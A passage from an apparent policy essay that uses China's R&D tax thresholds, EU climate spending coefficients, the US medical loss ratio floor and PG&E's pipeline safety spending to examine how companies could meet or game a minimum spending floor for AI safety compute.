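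*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the tax returns of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. In 2011, R&D spending clustered just above 6% of sales for small firms, 4% for medium firms and 3% for large firms, and no group clustered at another group's threshold. Economists call this pattern *bunching*. If the thresholds had no influence, the number of firms should change smoothly from one level of R&D spending to the next.

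Large foreign-owned firms provide a good check that the tax cut caused the bunching. Before 2008 they already paid low tax rates, so they had little to gain from the programme and did not bunch. They began to bunch at 3% after the reform took away their special rates.

To estimate how much reported R&D had risen, Chen and colleagues worked out what the distribution would have been without the programme. They fitted a smooth curve to the firms well below and well above each threshold, which the tax cut should not have affected, and extended it across the range in between. There were fewer firms below the threshold than the curve predicts, and more above it. The number of missing firms below should equal the number of extra firms above, since these are the same firms after raising their reported R&D.

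By this method, the programme raised reported R&D in the affected range by 25% for large firms, 17% for medium firms and 10% for small firms in 2011. These averages include many firms that did not respond to the programme. At least half of the large firms that could have moved up to the threshold stayed below it, probably because they could not meet the other conditions or found the application too expensive.

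Bunching can't show whether the additional R&D was real. A firm that hires engineers until it reaches 3% looks the same in these data as one that relabels its travel budget as R&D. The cluster of Indian companies at 2% is ambiguous for the same reason.

### The drop in administrative costs

Chinese accounting rules class R&D as an administrative expense, alongside office salaries, business travel and office equipment. Tax officials and company executives told Chen and colleagues that these other administrative expenses were the ones firms were most likely to relabel as R&D. Inventing an expense is harder, because the tax authority keeps records of invoices between firms.

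Relabelling of this kind shows up in a firm's accounts as a fall in other administrative costs. For example, two firms each have sales of 1,000, R&D of 20 and other administrative costs of 60. One hires researchers for 10, which raises its R&D to 30 and leaves its other administrative costs at 60. The other reclassifies 10 of its administrative costs as R&D, which also raises its R&D to 30 but cuts its other administrative costs to 50. Both firms now report R&D of 3% of sales.

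Chen and colleagues therefore compared other administrative costs, as a share of sales, across firms with different levels of R&D. The share fell abruptly at the threshold, by 0.8 percentage points for large firms, 1.3 for medium firms and 1.4 for small ones. The drop for large firms is about a quarter of the 3% they have to report. Each group's drop appeared only at its own threshold, which makes it hard to explain by anything except the tax cut.

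Some of the drop could still be legitimate. A firm that wants the tax cut may check its books more carefully and find real R&D that it had filed under office costs. It may also cut its travel budget to pay for researchers. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop came from real changes, their other estimates stayed almost the same. The firms that choose to apply also differ from those that don't, so the size of the drop alone doesn't measure relabelling.

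Firms could also have reached the threshold by understating their sales. Average sales should then have dipped just above each threshold, but Chen and colleagues found no dip. Nor did firms overstate their sales to get into a larger size class with a lower threshold. The likely reasons are that customers' invoices give the tax office a second record of sales, and that owners judge managers by their sales. An AI company's total compute is harder to understate if its cloud suppliers also have to report how much they sold it.

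### How much of the R&D was real

To turn the two patterns into one estimate, Chen and colleagues built a model in which each firm chooses how much real R&D to do and how much to relabel. Relabelling carries an expected cost, which is the chance of getting caught times the punishment. If a firm relabels a fraction *δ* of the R&D it reports, the cost per yuan reported is

$$h(\delta) = \frac{e^{\eta\delta}-1}{\eta}.$$

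If relabelling were easy, *η* would be low and administrative costs would fall sharply at the threshold. The best fit to the data is an *η* of about 6.8, which means the cost of relabelling one more yuan rises steeply as the relabelled share grows. It is about five times the cost of the first yuan at a share of 24%, and about 17 times at 42%.

In the fitted model, firms that responded to the tax cut relabelled 24.2% of their reported R&D on average. A tenth of them relabelled less than 4.3%, and another tenth relabelled more than 42.3%. The firms that relabelled the largest shares mostly had few good research projects available. Real R&D also rose, by 16.4% at the median firm.

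The 24.2% is a share of all reported R&D, including what firms would have done without the tax cut, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of the response was real. For a large firm at exactly 3%, with the average relabelled share and the median real increase, the figures are roughly as follows:

| | Share of sales |
|---|---|
| Reported R&D | 3.00% |
| Relabelled part | 0.73% |
| Real R&D | 2.27% |
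| Real R&D without the tax cut | 1.95% |
| Rise in reported R&D | 1.05% |
| Rise in real R&D | 0.32% |

Additionality is 0.32/1.05, or about 30%. This is only a rough guide because it combines an average with a median, but most of the rise in such a firm's reported R&D was relabelling. A regulator who learned that a quarter of a lab's safety spending was relabelled could likewise misjudge how much real spending a floor added.

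Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling a firm's R&D raises its productivity by 9%, and that the programme raised productivity by an average of 0.8% among firms in the affected range. These gains came from the real part of the increase in R&D, since renaming office costs would not have raised productivity. Safety researchers have no equally good measure of results, so a regulator would find it harder to check whether extra safety spending had been real.

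Relabelling may also depend on how the government organises its audits. A tax credit for every additional yuan of R&D is a common alternative to a threshold. In the model, the credit would be far cheaper for a given rise in real R&D if nobody relabelled. If firms relabelled 24% under both policies, it would cost the government about 65% more than the Chinese programme, InnoCom. Chen and colleagues expect relabelling to be easier under a credit, because the tax office has to spread its inspectors over every firm that claims it, while under InnoCom they can concentrate on the applicants. A safety floor would apply to only a few leading AI developers, so inspectors could examine each one closely.

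However, the Chinese programme was voluntary, and the firms that applied were more productive and had better research opportunities than those that stayed out. A compulsory floor would also cover the companies that found real safety work hardest, and in the Chinese model, firms of that kind relabel the most.

### How the EU counts climate spending

In 2013 the leaders of the EU's member states agreed that at least 20% of the EU's entire 2014 to 2020 budget of about €1,075 billion would go to climate action. Most of the budget was mainly for other purposes, such as supporting farmers or poorer regions, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, needed a way to decide how much of each programme counted towards the target.

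It gave each type of spending a coefficient of 100% if it expected a significant contribution to climate goals, 40% for a moderate one and 0% for little or none. If *S* is the money in each category, *c* its coefficient and *B* the total budget, the reported share is

$$\frac{\sum c_i S_i}{B}.$$

Under this method, €100 million for a project with a moderate contribution adds €40 million to the climate total. The Commission adapted the method from labels that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, introduced in 1998 to show the purposes of foreign aid. The OECD did not design those labels to produce exact amounts. They appealed to the Commission mainly because they required little paperwork.

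In June 2021 the Commission reported that the EU had spent €216 billion on climate action, or 20.1% of the budget. In *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022), the European Court of Auditors kept the Commission's three coefficients but reconsidered which one should apply to each large spending category. It concluded that the Commission's total was at least €72 billion too high and that the real share was about 13%.

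Seven categories account for €70 billion of this. The table shows the coefficient the Commission used and the one the auditors' corrections imply.

| Spending | Counted as climate (€ billion) | Commission's coefficient | Auditors' implied coefficient | Overstated by (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payments to farmers, except "greening" | 17.5 | 8% | 0% | 17.5 |
| Farms in areas with natural constraints | 16.1 | 100% | 0% | 16.1 |
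| Farm environment and climate schemes | 15.7 | 100% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Organic farming | 7.5 | 100% | 40% | 4.5 |
| Village services and local development | 11.6 | 40% | 0% | 11.6 |
| Railways | 15.3 | 100% | 40% | 9.2 |
| Electricity networks | 2.8 | 100% | 40% | 1.7 |

The Commission derived the 8% for direct payments from the part of their payment that farmers could lose for breaking certain rules, some of which protect the soil. It used 20% of the payments as a stand-in for this penalty and applied the 40% coefficient to that amount. The auditors replied that the usual penalty was far below 20% and that many farmers got only a warning.

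In the auditors' sample of 17 projects for basic services and village renewal, ten were local roads and only two had a link to climate action. For local development projects, the auditors found a link in one of 78 projects in one sample and one of 18 in another.

### What the audit left in

The auditors accepted €28 billion for "greening", payments to farmers for practices that are supposed to help the climate and the environment. The money qualified under the Commission's method because the relevant law mentions climate objectives. But several studies found that greening had changed farming practices on only 2 to 5% of farmland, because most farmers already did what it required. This is largely substitution. Leaving out the greening money as well reduces the climate share from 13% to about 11%.

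The auditors did not estimate what the EU would have spent without the target, so the remaining €144 billion is only an estimate of spending relevant to the climate. Some of it would probably have gone to the same railways and farms anyway. The Chinese study is stronger on this point because it compared firms' real R&D with an estimate of what it would have been without the tax cut.

The Commission's method also doesn't account for harm. Modelling studies suggest that the EU's farm emissions would be 2.5 to 4.2% lower without direct payments, mainly because farmers would keep fewer cattle, although higher emissions abroad would offset part of the reduction. A programme can therefore add billions to the climate spending total while raising emissions. A minimum spending share for AI safety would have the same problem if research counted towards it also advanced AI capabilities.

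Some of the counting was inconsistent. Railway projects had a coefficient of 100% under one EU fund and 40% under two others. For the European Social Fund, which supports jobs and training, the Commission included €1.5 billion that national governments had paid. Most of the other figures came from budgets or commitments, not payments. In three large sets of programmes, recipients had spent between 41% and 68% of the budgeted money when the auditors checked, though they still had time to spend more.

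The Commission went back to the transport and energy projects in its infrastructure fund, the Connecting Europe Facility, and recounted them using the more generous coefficients planned for 2021 to 2027. This raised the fund's climate contribution from €11 billion to €21 billion. Without the additional €10 billion, the total would have been about €206 billion, or 19.2% of the budget, and the EU would have missed its target under its own accounting method.

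### The Commission's reply

The Commission rejected the main finding. According to Climate Home News' *European Commission overreported climate spending by €72 billion, auditors find*, it called the method "solid and reliable", saying that the assumptions were clear and reasonable and that it had applied them correctly. The Commission now put the share at 20.6%. ESG Today's *Auditor Finds EU Climate Spend Overstated by €72 Billion, Reporting Unreliable* reports that it also argued that many of the weaknesses were unavoidable in a method that combines very different programmes.

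The Commission has a point that the coefficients require judgement. Nothing in the accounts determines whether organic farming should count at 40% or 100%, and the auditors call their own figures indicative. Organic farms use less fertiliser and may have better soil, but their lower yields can shift production and emissions elsewhere. A reasonable person could put the overstatement well above or below €72 billion. But the claim that the Commission applied its method correctly is hard to accept, because similar railways had different coefficients and an EU total included national money.

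The Commission accepted most of the recommendations but refused to identify spending that might harm the climate, saying that existing rules already required checks for harm. Such reporting is possible, since France does it for its national budget. Its 2020 figures classed 6.6% of spending as good for the environment, 1.7% as bad and 0.9% as mixed.

### The 2021–2027 budget and after

For 2021 to 2027 the EU raised its climate spending target to 30%. The Commission said it now judged spending by its expected effect rather than its intention. Some changes made the counting stricter. The share of payments to farms in areas with natural constraints that counts as climate spending fell from 100% to 40%, and port facilities for transporting fossil fuels no longer count under the regional funds. Those funds and the EU's pandemic recovery fund also adopted a rule against doing "significant harm"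 to environmental goals, although governments could still support some fossil fuel projects with recovery money.

Other changes went the opposite way. Ordinary income support for farmers received a coefficient of 40%, which the European Court of Auditors had already called unrealistic. The Commission also removed an inconsistency between railway projects by choosing the higher coefficient, which moved major projects under the regional funds from 40% to 100%.

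The European Commission now projects climate spending of €662 billion for 2021 to 2027, or 34% of the budget including the recovery fund. Changes in coefficients make this share hard to compare with the earlier 20%, so the two percentages don't show how much of the increase is new climate work.

The proposed budget for 2028 to 2034 would make comparison even harder. Agence Europe's *European Commission defends its position on budgetary support for climate action* reports that in July 2025 the Commission proposed a single 35% share for the environment, climate and industrial transition combined. The European Court of Auditors (2026) has objected that the totals would again come from estimates instead of actual spending, and that some of the proposed coefficients are wrong.

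### Hidden misreporting and generous counting

The overstatements in China and the EU are similar in size, at about 24% and 34% of the reported amounts, but they call for different remedies. A Chinese firm that books a sales trip as research has made a false statement. An inspector can ask for the ticket and fine the firm, and the model suggests that each additional yuan of relabelling is riskier than the last. The EU's railway money did pay for railways, so inspectors could have confirmed every railway invoice without changing the climate total, although more inspectors would have caught the misplaced national money.

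Generous counting also causes no visible change in the accounts like the drop in administrative costs, because nothing moves from one account to another. The auditors found it by comparing similar projects under different funds and by checking each coefficient against research on emissions. These checks require knowledge of the subject as well as access to the accounts.

Climate coefficients seem to be more accurate when they apply to narrower categories of spending. For the regional and cohesion funds, the Commission applied them to specific types of investment, and the auditors found an overstatement of at least €0.7 billion out of more than €50 billion. For rural development, it applied them to broad aims such as "restoring, preserving and enhancing ecosystems", and the overstatement was at least €41.6 billion. EU law had fixed the coefficients in both cases, but that was not enough to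 make them accurate. Detail isn't enough either, because the Commission assessed railways in the infrastructure fund project by project and still chose a coefficient that the auditors thought too high.

The Commission also had an interest in the result, because it managed the budget, chose many of the coefficients and announced whether the EU had met its target. An AI company that decided which of its own projects counted as safety would have the same conflict of interest.

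### A mixed AI project

Suppose a lab trains a model on thousands of office tasks so that it follows instructions more reliably and admits when it has failed. The project uses 100 units of compute. Assume 30 go to training the model not to deceive and testing whether it does, which the lab would skip if it cared only about sales, and the other 70 make the model better at work customers pay for. Real projects rarely divide so neatly, but the example needs a true figure to compare other figures with.

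If the rule counts only the 30 units and the lab needs 45 to reach its floor, staff could relabel 15 units of ordinary office-task training as work on deception, as in the Chinese R&D case. The lab would then record a rise in safety compute from 30 to 45 and a fall in ordinary training from 70 to 55.

An honest lab could produce the same records. A Chinese firm can pay for new researchers without touching its office costs, so a fall in those costs is suspicious. But a lab with a fixed number of chips has to take new safety compute from something else, so a fall in ordinary training is what a regulator would hope to see. The inspector would have to check how the lab used the 15 units of compute. The bunching method would not help much either, because a handful of labs is too few to draw a smooth curve.

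Under the EU's approach, the regulator would give the whole project one coefficient, and the lab could report everything truthfully. The table shows how much spending would count for the original project, and how much would count if the lab added another 100 units of ordinary training but no more work on deception.

| Counting method | Original project, 100 units | Larger project, 200 units |
|---|---|---|
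| Accurate split | 30 | 30 |
| Coefficient of 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Coefficient of 40% | 40 | 80 |
| Coefficient of 100% | 100 | 200 |

A coefficient of 40% is quite close for the original project, but it also gives the lab 40 units of credit for the additional training, which adds no safety work. A coefficient that is right on average can therefore still reward a lab for expanding the commercial part of its mixed projects. A coefficient of 0% avoids this, but it gives the lab a reason to drop the 30 useful units or move them to a separate project, where they might be less effective.

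The lab could also persuade the regulator to count the same work at a higher rate. If it finished the year 60 units short of its floor, raising the original project's coefficient from 40% to 100% would bring it into compliance without reassigning any chips. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the coefficients before the year began and applying any change only to later years.

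## The spending floor for US health insurers

The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, has required US health insurers since 2011 to spend at least 80 or 85% of their premiums on medical care and on improving its quality. An insurer that spends less must refund the difference to its customers. Congress wanted the rule to lower premiums, but insurers below the floor moved towards it mainly by paying more in medical claims. Researchers also suspect that some insurers now count profit as spending on care.

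### What counts towards the floor

Insurers call the share they spend on care the *medical loss ratio*, because they count claims as losses. The floor is 80% for policies sold to individuals and small employers, and 85% for large employers. An insurer has to meet it separately in each state and market, so a high share in Ohio can't make up for a low one in Texas. The calculation now uses a three-year average (McGough, Ortaliza and Cox, 2026, *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates*). About two-thirds of people with insurance through their work are outside the rule, because their employers pay the claims themselves.

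The federal regulation, eCFR's *Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio*, defines the ratio as

$$\text{MLR} = \frac{C + Q}{P - T},$$

where *C* is medical claims, *Q* is spending on quality improvement, *P* is premiums, and *T* is taxes and regulatory fees. An insurer with premiums of 100, taxes and fees of 4, claims of 76 and quality spending of 1 has a ratio of 77/96, or 80.2%. It passes, although only 76% of its premiums went to claims.

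Quality improvement includes programmes that reduce medical errors or keep patients from returning to hospital. Congress let insurers count this spending toward the floor so that the rule would not discourage it, but it comes to only about 1% of premiums. Advertising and most salaries don't count. Neither does the cost of bargaining with hospitals over prices, even though bargaining can save customers a lot of money.

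### Three ways to reach 80%

Ignoring taxes and quality spending, an insurer with premiums of 100 and claims of 70 can satisfy the law by paying its customers a rebate of 10, cutting premiums to 87.5, or letting claims rise to 80.

The most profitable choice depends on what it costs to keep claims low. Suppose the insurer spends 12 on administration, including 3 on staff who negotiate prices and question doubtful bills. Without those staff, claims would be 80.

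| | Premiums | Claims | Rebate | Administration | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 100 | 70 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Pay a rebate | 100 | 70 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Cut premiums | 87.5 | 70 | 0 | 12 | 5.5 |
| Let claims rise | 100 | 80 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Later, raise both by a tenth | 110 | 88 | 0 | 9 | 13 |

Before the rule, spending 3 on cost control saved the insurer 10 and raised its profit from 11 to 18. Under the rule, the 10 goes to customers, so the same spending lowers its profit from 11 to 8. Cutting premiums might attract new customers, but the insurer would need twice as many to earn 11.

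The last row is the reason higher claims can pay better over time. If *k* is the floor, the most that an insurer can keep for overheads and profit is

$$P - C = \frac{1-k}{k}\,C.$$

An insurer at the 80% floor can keep 25 cents for overhead and profit for every dollar it pays in claims. The rule limits this amount as a percentage of premiums but not in dollars, so the insurer can keep more only if its claims grow. Competition restrains this incentive, because customers may leave an insurer that raises its premiums. However, the market for individual policies was highly concentrated in most states before the reform, and insurers that had been below the floor tended to operate where competition was weaker.

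### What happened to claims and premiums

The main study of the rule is *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019). It uses the annual accounts that insurers filed for each state from 2005 to 2013, and stops there because much larger reforms began in 2014. The floor was binding for many insurers. Twenty-nine states already had some version of the floor, but the median state threshold was only 65% and enforcement was weak. In 2010, 52% of people with individual policies had an insurer whose claims were below 80% of premiums.

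Cicala and colleagues compared insurers that had been below the floor with those that had not. They grouped insurers by their average ratio over the five years before the rule, so that one unusually healthy year would not put an insurer in the wrong group. The table shows the estimated effects on insurers below the floor in the individual market.

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss ratio | +6.6 points | +8.2 points | +9.4 points |
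| Claims per customer | +4.8% | +9.5% | +11.2% |
| Premiums per customer | −3.6% | −1.0% | −0.8% |

Over the three years, claims rose by an average of 6.8%, with a 95% range of about 1 to 13%. Claims rose more at insurers that had been further below the floor. The estimated effect on employer policies was smaller, about 2%, and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

It is less certain that the rule failed to lower premiums than the usual summary suggests. Premiums fell by 2.5% on average, with a range from a 7% fall to a 2% rise. When Cicala and colleagues accounted for how far each insurer had been below the floor, they found that premiums fell in the first year, but the effect then shrank by more than half. The data rule out that insurers complied mainly by cutting premiums, since the average insurer below the floor would have needed to cut them by about 10%.

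Other parts of the reform could also have raised claims. At about the same time, insurers had to cover some preventive care for free, drop lifetime limits on what they would pay, and let parents keep children on their policies until 26. Cicala and colleagues checked whether an influx of sicker customers could explain the rise. Even if enrolment had grown by 20%, the new customers would have had to cost 42% more than the old ones. That check can't rule out an effect from ending lifetime limits, which would raise claims even if enrolment stayed the same and may have mattered more to insurers with stingy policies. But by 2013 a cluster of insurers had appeared close to the 80% floor, which suggests that the floor was the main cause.

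Relabelling explains little of the rise. Spending on quality improvement was too small to move the ratio much. Administrative costs fell by about 13%, which was less than 2% of premiums, while claims rose by about 5% of premiums. Even if insurers had relabelled the entire administrative cut as care, that would explain only about a third of the increase. These figures are rough because detailed cost data start in 2010, but they fit the example in which the insurer stops paying for cost control.

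It is less clear whether the extra claims spending benefited customers. Insurers may have made their policies more generous, or they may have paid hospitals more for the same treatment. The accounts don't show which happened, and Cicala and colleagues decline to say whether the rule made people better or worse off. Marone told the American Economic Association that part of such a large increase probably went toward lowering patients' out-of-pocket costs. If so, some customers got better insurance for roughly the same premium, which is a different benefit from the one Congress intended.

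The floor may also have pulled some ratios down, as India's 2% rule did for companies that had been spending more. *Health Insurers' Claims and Premiums Under the Affordable Care Act* (Callaghan, Plummer and Wempe, 2020) found that plans both above and below the minimum moved towards it. But it uses annual changes, so some of this movement may be ratios returning to normal after an unusual year. Cicala and colleagues found much less movement above the threshold than below it.

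### Estimates that turn out too high

An insurer has to report its claims before patients and hospitals have sent in all their bills, so it adds an estimate of what it still owes. If true claims are 78 and the estimate brings the reported total to 80, the insurer avoids a rebate of 2, and nobody can prove at the time that the estimate was dishonest.

*Accounting-Based Regulation* (Eastman, Eckles and Van Buskirk, 2018; published in *The Accounting Review* in 2021) compared insurers' first estimates of their claims with later revisions. The rule averages several years, so insurers report each year's claims again in later filings. For example, they first estimated their 2015 claims in 2016 and could revise the figure in 2017 and 2018. Honest errors should go in both directions, but the first estimates were consistently too high where an accurate figure would have triggered a rebate. The pattern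 was strongest among publicly traded insurers, especially those with poor financial reporting.

Fisher College of Business' *Health insurers are over-reporting the cost of benefits*, an article from Van Buskirk's university, reports that about 14% of the insurers with a reason to overestimate these costs did so. The overestimates reduced rebates in the sample by $219 million over five years, or roughly 10%. Across all insurers, the loss to customers would be about $400 million. The method can't identify which insurers overestimated deliberately, since any single high estimate may have been an honest mistake, but a regulator doesn't need to know. Eastman and colleagues suggest recalculating the rebate from the revised figures and making the insurer pay what it should have paid, which would remove most of the gain from a high estimate.

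An AI company could report its safety compute from usage logs, so it has less need for such estimates. If a law accepted forecasts or budgets instead, the company could promise a large safety programme and then quietly run a smaller one.

### When the insurer owns the clinic

A payment to a doctor counts as care in the loss ratio, whoever owns the practice. Suppose the insurer with premiums of 100 buys the clinics that treat its customers. The clinics provide the same care as before, worth 70 at market prices, but now charge 80 for it. The insurer reports a ratio of 80% and owes no rebate. Its parent company receives the extra 10 through the clinics, so the parent has as much left for overheads and profit as before the rule.

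Insurers have bought many clinics. The largest owner is UnitedHealth Group, which sells insurance as UnitedHealthcare and provides care as Optum. Its Optum Health division had revenue of $100.5 billion in 2025, 63% of it from UnitedHealth's own plans, according to Becker's ASC's *Insurers’ physician ownership*, which summarises a September 2026 analysis by the Brookings Institution.

In *UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers*, Arnold and Fulton (2025) looked for inflated prices in data that the government makes insurers publish. UnitedHealthcare paid independent providers 38% more than its rivals did and Optum providers 62% more, which implies a 17% premium for Optum (1.62/1.38). The comparison with rivals allows for the possibility that Optum's doctors are expensive, because rivals would then pay them more too. Where UnitedHealthcare had at least a quarter of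 the market, the premium was 61%. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers' explanation is that weak competition lets an insurer charge more, so the floor is more likely to limit its profit there.

UnitedHealth called the study "flat-out wrong" and said that it pays Optum about the same as other providers. Its criticism of the sample is fair. Fierce Healthcare's *Study suggests UnitedHealthcare pays Optum docs more than other providers* reports that the data cover 14 billing codes and that only 705 of more than 385,000 observations are payments from UnitedHealthcare to Optum. The 61% figure must be based on even fewer payments. UnitedHealthcare could also have another reason to pay Optum more, such as putting rival practices at a disadvantage.

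There is also suggestive evidence from Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that the government pays to cover mostly older people. Their floor is 85%. Brookings' *Medicare Advantage spending, medical loss ratios, and related businesses* examined plans from 2016 to 2019. When the share of a plan's medical spending that went to companies with the same owner was 10 percentage points higher, its spending per member was about 1.4% higher, enough to raise its loss ratio by 1.3 points. However, plans that sent more than a tenth of their spending to such companies generally had lower loss ratios than the others, which would be surprising if they were all padding their claims. The plans may also differ in ways the data don't record.

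A working paper described in Brown University School of Public Health's *When UnitedHealth bought doctor practices, Medicare Advantage spending rose* (2026) has a better design because it follows practices through a change of owner. Spending rose after the purchases, but care stayed the same. This is consistent with inflated prices, but owners can also profit in Medicare Advantage by recording more illness, because the government pays more for patients whose records show it. The American Institutes for Research (2026) reports a 25% increase in patients' risk scores under ownership or risk-sharing arrangements, with no sign that the patients used more care.

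Integration can have legitimate benefits, since a single owner may coordinate treatment better and avoid paying two profit margins on it. A regulator therefore can't treat every payment within a group as suspect. Brookings has proposed that the regulator and each company agree in advance on how to set internal prices, using outside benchmarks. Tax authorities already check internal prices this way to stop companies from shifting profits.

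### The case for the rule

The rule's clearest achievement is the rebates, which McGough and colleagues put at $14.4 billion since 2012. That includes $1.6 billion in 2025, when people with individual policies received an average of $233. The largest payments came in 2020 and 2021, because insurers had raised premiums too steeply in 2018 and people used less care than expected during the pandemic. Without the rule, insurers would probably have kept most of that money. A floor with a rebate protects customers well when an insurer has overcharged by accident, because the insurer can't buy more care for a year that has ended.

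Overheads also seem to have fallen, and presumably some of the spending cut was waste. The reporting rules are fairly strict. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), an insurer must put each expense in one category or split it proportionally between categories, and must describe its method in detail. The government examines insurers' returns, but Eastman and colleagues describe the oversight as lax.

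Official estimates, however, overstate the savings. The agency that runs the rule has calculated what premiums would have been without it by applying the old loss ratios to current claims. For the insurer in the example, claims of 80 at the old ratio of 70% imply premiums of about 114, so the agency would count 14 in savings. But if claims would have stayed at 70 without the rule, premiums would have been 100, and customers have saved nothing.

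The incentive to let costs rise also applies only to insurers near or below the floor. In 2025, claims averaged 93% of premiums in the individual market, and an insurer at that level loses a dollar of profit for each extra dollar of claims. Regulators slightly weakened the incentive for insurers near or below the floor in 2020, when they let insurers that share savings with customers who choose cheaper providers count those payments as care. If a customer picks a clinic that charges $600 instead of $1,000 and receives $200, the insurer counts $800, so its ratio falls less than if it could count only the $600.

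### From insurance to AI safety

Any floor on a ratio weakens the incentive to do the counted work efficiently. Suppose that an AI company uses 100 units of compute and must devote 25 to safety, of which 10 run a monitor that screens for misuse. Its engineers design a smaller monitor that catches just as much misuse with 4 units. Safety compute falls to 19, and the company is out of compliance. The floor works well if the company can give the 6 spare units to researchers with good safety experiments waiting. Otherwise, the easiest response is to keep the wasteful monitor.

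The pull towards higher costs should still be weaker than in insurance. The care that counts towards an insurer's floor is also what it sells, so it can recover higher costs through premiums. An AI company mostly can't pass higher safety research costs on to customers, so it has no reason to want costly safety work beyond the floor. It would prefer to report high costs for work that costs it less, which makes internal prices the more worrying part of the insurance record. If the floor were in dollars, a company with its own data centres could charge its safety team $15 for chips that cost $10 to run, and its reported safety spending on those chips would rise by half with no change in the research. A floor in units of compute would prevent this, provided the units reflect what the chips can do.

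Patients also get some benefit even from treatment that costs too much, whereas nobody benefits from a safety experiment that a company runs only to use up its quota. Insurers can pay the rebate instead of buying needless care, but in the example they earn less that way than by letting claims rise. An AI company with 6 units to fill loses the same compute whether it wastes them or lends them to outside researchers, so if the law accepted such loans in place of the company's own safety work, the company would have little reason to waste the compute.

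## Safety money at utilities and in hazardous industries

Unlike health insurers, which must refund the difference if they spend too little on care, gas and electricity companies can often keep money they don't spend on safety work, even when a regulator has let them raise their prices to pay for it. The best-documented case is Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern California. On 9 September 2010, one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. Auditors working for the state later concluded that PG&E had for years spent less on its pipelines than its prices allowed for, while earning more profit than its regulator had authorised.

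### The dispute over PG&E's spending

The California Public Utilities Commission, which sets PG&E's prices, hired Overland Consulting to compare the company's spending on gas pipelines and storage with the amounts the commission had approved. Overland's project manager, Gary Harpster, revised the results after criticism from PG&E's expert, Matthew O'Loughlin (Harpster, 2012, *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster*). The table compares Harpster's figures with O'Loughlin's, which are taken from Harpster's testimony. Return on equity is profit as a share of what shareholders have invested.

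| | Overland's audit | PG&E's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Operations and maintenance, 1997–2010 | $40 million below approved | $19 million above |
| Capital projects, 1997–2010 | $117 million below approved | $262 million above |
| Average return on equity, 1999–2010 | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Revenue beyond what the authorised return required, 1999–2010 | $435 million | $480 million |

Both sides agreed that the business had earned far more than its authorised return of 10.6 to 11.4%, but they disagreed about whether PG&E had neglected its pipes. Harpster has the better argument on operations, because O'Loughlin's figure, a small overspend, includes $22 million that PG&E spent responding to the explosion. Excluding that money leaves a small shortfall.

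On capital projects, the two experts started from almost the same actual spending, about $1.62 billion, but differed by nearly $380 million on how much the commission had approved. Wetzell (2014), the administrative law judge in the case, explained why in *Presiding Officer's Decision*. In every year but one, the commission had approved a settlement between PG&E and other parties instead of deciding how much each kind of work should cost. The experts had to estimate those amounts from the settlements, and Wetzell concluded that neither expert's method could show whether PG&E had overspent or underspent. For 2004, the one year when the commission decided the case itself, the experts largely agreed that PG&E had spent about $70 million less than approved, although its accounts did not separate safety work from other maintenance.

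PG&E therefore did not keep hundreds of millions of dollars meant for safety. A 2012 draft decision by the California Public Utilities Commission came close to saying it did when it blamed consistent underspending for about $430 million in excess earnings. In Harpster's own figures, $244 million of the surplus arose because PG&E took in more revenue than the commission had expected. Lower spending on operations and maintenance explains about $43 million, or a tenth. The rest came from other costs, probably including the cost of financing equipment that PG&E had not built.

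A second Overland audit covered the smaller pipes that carry gas to homes. KPBS (2013) reports that this business earned an average return of 12.7% from 2003 to 2010, compared with an authorised average of 11.3%. PG&E disputed some of the findings and said it had recently spent more than it received from customers. *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds*, from the Consumer Federation of California, reports that the excess included money for bill collection and administration as well as safety, and that the auditors could not trace exactly how PG&E had used it.

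### Why PG&E could keep the surplus

A commission that approves $100 million for pipeline maintenance sets prices high enough to bring in $100 million, but the utility does not have to spend that amount on maintenance. If it spends $90 million, its shareholders keep the other $10 million, and if it spends $110 million, they cover the extra $10 million. California regulators normally can't change past prices, so customers could not recover the surplus the audit found at PG&E. Under the same rule, the 2012 draft would have stopped PG&E from charging customers for emergency pipeline work it had done before the commission approved the plan.

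A utility that wants to save money without hurting its long-term earnings will look to cut inspections and repairs before capital projects. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Safety-Related Spending Accountability Report for Pacific Gas and Electric* (2016) explains that a utility earns a return on a new pipeline for as long as customers are paying off its cost, but earns nothing extra on an inspection. Cutting either raises this year's profit, but cutting the pipeline also lowers profit in later years.

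Leaving utilities this freedom is reasonable because they draw up their spending plans about two years ahead, and a company that discovers dangerous leaks should be able to move money to repairing them. The commission says a utility must spend whatever safe service requires, even if that is more than the approved amount.

Wetzell applied this standard and did not need to settle the dispute over approved amounts. Internal documents showed that managers had cut safety budgets sharply from 2008 to 2010. In 2008 they gave maintenance projects 47% less than the gas division had requested, and staff warned that reliable operation was "jeopardized at the current level of funding". Wetzell ruled that the cuts were an unsafe practice and broke state law from January 2008 until the day of the explosion.

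In April 2015 the commission voted to penalise PG&E $1.6 billion (ABC30, *California regulators vote to penalize PG&E $1.6 billion for deadly gas pipeline*). The proposal it voted on (Picker, 2015, *Decision Different of President Picker*) included a $300 million fine, down from $950 million in an earlier version. In its appeal, PG&E (2014) had asked the commission to consider what its shareholders had spent, and planned to spend, on gas safety. This raises the substitution problem again, because some of that safety work was probably necessary whatever the penalty.

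### Balancing accounts

A regulator can remove the reward for underspending by putting the approved money in a *balancing account*, which tracks the difference between approved and actual spending. With a *one-way* account, the utility returns unspent money to customers but has to absorb spending above a cap. With a *two-way* account, it still returns unspent money, but it can later recover extra spending from customers if the regulator finds the spending reasonable.

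| | Utility spends $80 million | Utility spends $120 million |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing account | Shareholders keep $20 million | Shareholders pay $20 million |
| One-way account | Customers get $20 million back | Shareholders pay $20 million |
| Two-way account | Customers get $20 million back | Customers pay $20 million if the regulator agrees |

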